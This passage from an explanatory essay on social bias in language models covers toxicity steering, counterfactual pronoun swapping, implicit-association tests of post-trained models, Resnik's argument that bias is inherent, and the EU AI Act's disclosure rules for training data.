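Without any correction, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the model trained on clean text. After every kind of correction, it was less toxic. Strong steering also made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so weak steering gives a fairer comparison. With weak steering, both models predicted text about equally well, and the 4chan model's toxicity score was less than half the other model's. Steering became less effective when more than 10 percent of the training data was toxic.

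The result may not carry over to large models, whose training corpora are so big that some toxic text remains even after filtering. The outputs were scored with Perspective API, which has its own faults. Li and colleagues also studied toxicity rather than stereotypes, and open abuse may be easier to isolate than the assumption that a nurse is a woman. Adding the forum text only makes the model worse for anyone who uses it without the correction.

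### Swapping the words for groups

Developers can change an association without deleting anything. In counterfactual data augmentation, a program copies sentences and swaps the words for groups, so that "the nurse finished her shift" also appears as "the nurse finished his shift". If a corpus makes nurses women in a share p of its sentences and the program swaps a randomly chosen fraction s of them in place, the new share is

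(1 − s)p + s(1 − p)

If p is 90 percent, swapping half of the sentences gives an even split, while swapping an eighth gives 80 percent. The developer therefore has to decide whether the corpus should match the real profession, an equal society or something else, since the method doesn't determine the target.

In the Pythia project, which published a family of open models in 2023, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones, but not the reverse, in the last 7 or 21 percent of the models' pretraining text. The models then showed less gender bias on standard tests and lost little general ability. Changing a small part of the text late in training can therefore weaken an association that a model has already learned.

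Swapping words in training data is easiest with pronouns, but even then a crude program will produce men who are pregnant, and a sentence about a nurse's skirt keeps its stereotype after "her" becomes "his". Names, dialects and neighbourhoods can all indicate race, and they have no obvious opposites to swap. Swapping also doesn't help with a claim such as "immigrants are lazy", because the fault lies in the description, and replacing "immigrants" with "natives" in half of the sentences would apply that description equally to both groups.

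### What survives post-training

Keeping human text in the training data and pooling users' feedback can stop a loop from making these problems worse, but neither removes a stereotype that most people already share. To remove such stereotypes, developers rely mainly on post-training, which has made models much less likely to state a prejudice when someone asks for their opinion of a group.

Indirect tests give different results. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a psychological test that measures how readily people associate a group with an idea. *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (Jessica, 2024), a post on a statistics blog, reproduces one of the prompts. The model receives a list of words such as "home", "children", "wedding" and "management", and must write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each.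 Models tended to pair the words about home with women's names and those about the office with men's. In a second test, the models made decisions about people from different groups, and their word associations predicted those decisions.

Bai and colleagues found such associations in eight post-trained models, for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. This is probably because post-training teaches a model to be careful with questions that are recognisably about prejudice, and a list of household words does not look like such a question. The internal patterns that Fuentes and Mueller found behind balanced answers fit this explanation.

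The word test shows the direction of an association better than its strength, because the model must choose a name for every word and cannot answer "either". If the program always picks the likelier name, a model that favours Julia by 55 to 45 looks as biased as one that favours her by 99 to 1. A forced choice between two candidates has the same weakness, although a real employer with one vacancy also has to choose.

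Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models form new associations while they work. Their experiments resemble the game with Tufas and Wekis, in which people came to favour one invented group because its members happened to help first. If they are right, removing every old association would not be enough, because cleaning the corpus cannot prevent a bias about groups that do not appear in it.

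### Can a model separate prejudice from knowledge?

In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2025), the computational linguist Philip Resnik argues that these remedies fail because harmful bias is an inevitable result of how such models work. A model learns what words mean from the words that appear around them. Some of the patterns it finds are true by definition, such as that nurses work in health care. Others happen to be true, such as that many nurses wear scrubs. Still others are associations that people should not act on, such as that a nurse will be a woman. All three help the model predict the next word, and pretraining does not distinguish the third kind from the others. Post-training then adjusts the model's output without reorganising what it has learned.

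Training text contains people's objections to prejudice as well as the prejudice itself. A large corpus includes complaints about sexist assumptions, court rulings on discrimination and jokes that depend on the reader recognising a cliché. A model can learn from these which generalisations people consider unfair, and current chatbots can usually explain why a remark is a stereotype. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a model can represent an objectionable quality more distinctly after training on more examples of it.

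But recognising a stereotype does not prevent a model from using it. The models in Bai and colleagues' tests could give fair answers to direct questions and still assign the household words to Julia. Resnik's argument predicts this, although it does not show that better training could never fix it. People also learn from patterns that include prejudice, and some manage to ignore a stereotype when they make a decision.

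Whether an association is harmful also depends on its use. When a model translates a 1950s novel into a language with gendered nouns, it is reasonable to assume that an unnamed nurse is a woman. The same assumption is unfair when the model ranks applicants for a nursing job. Deleting the association to protect applicants would make the translation worse. This supports Resnik's view that nobody can simply cut the harmful associations out of a model, but it also suggests a practical remedy, which is to control what information the model receives and what it decides in each task. An employer can remove names and pronouns from applications before a model processes them, though other details may still reveal an applicant's gender.

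### What developers have to disclose

Outsiders could judge these remedies better if they knew what was in the training data. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models there to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission issued a template in July 2025. Companies must describe their sources by type, including public datasets, licensed material, crawled pages, users' data and synthetic text. They must name the largest public datasets and list the web domains that supplied the most crawled content, normally the top 10 percent. They must also explain how they respected publishers' refusals and removed illegal material. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

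An outsider could learn from the summary that a company crawled a particular forum or trained on its own users' conversations. The summary would not show whether that forum's members are over-represented, because the company does not have to say how much text came from each domain or how much remained after filtering. Even the total is vague, since one of the three size bands for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

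A summary of training data is not enough to test for bias amplification, which requires the text itself. The summary's section on synthetic data covers text that a developer chose to generate for training, but not synthetic pages that a crawler collects by accident. The first two claims in the chain are about what people see and believe, so the summary provides no evidence for or against them.

A company could make the third and fourth claims testable by giving researchers a random sample of its corpus, without publishing all of it. With 10,000 documents, they could estimate the share that takes a political side to within about half a percentage point, if the true share is near the 5 percent Ceron and colleagues found. Measuring how a corpus describes plumbers would take a larger sample, because few documents mention them.
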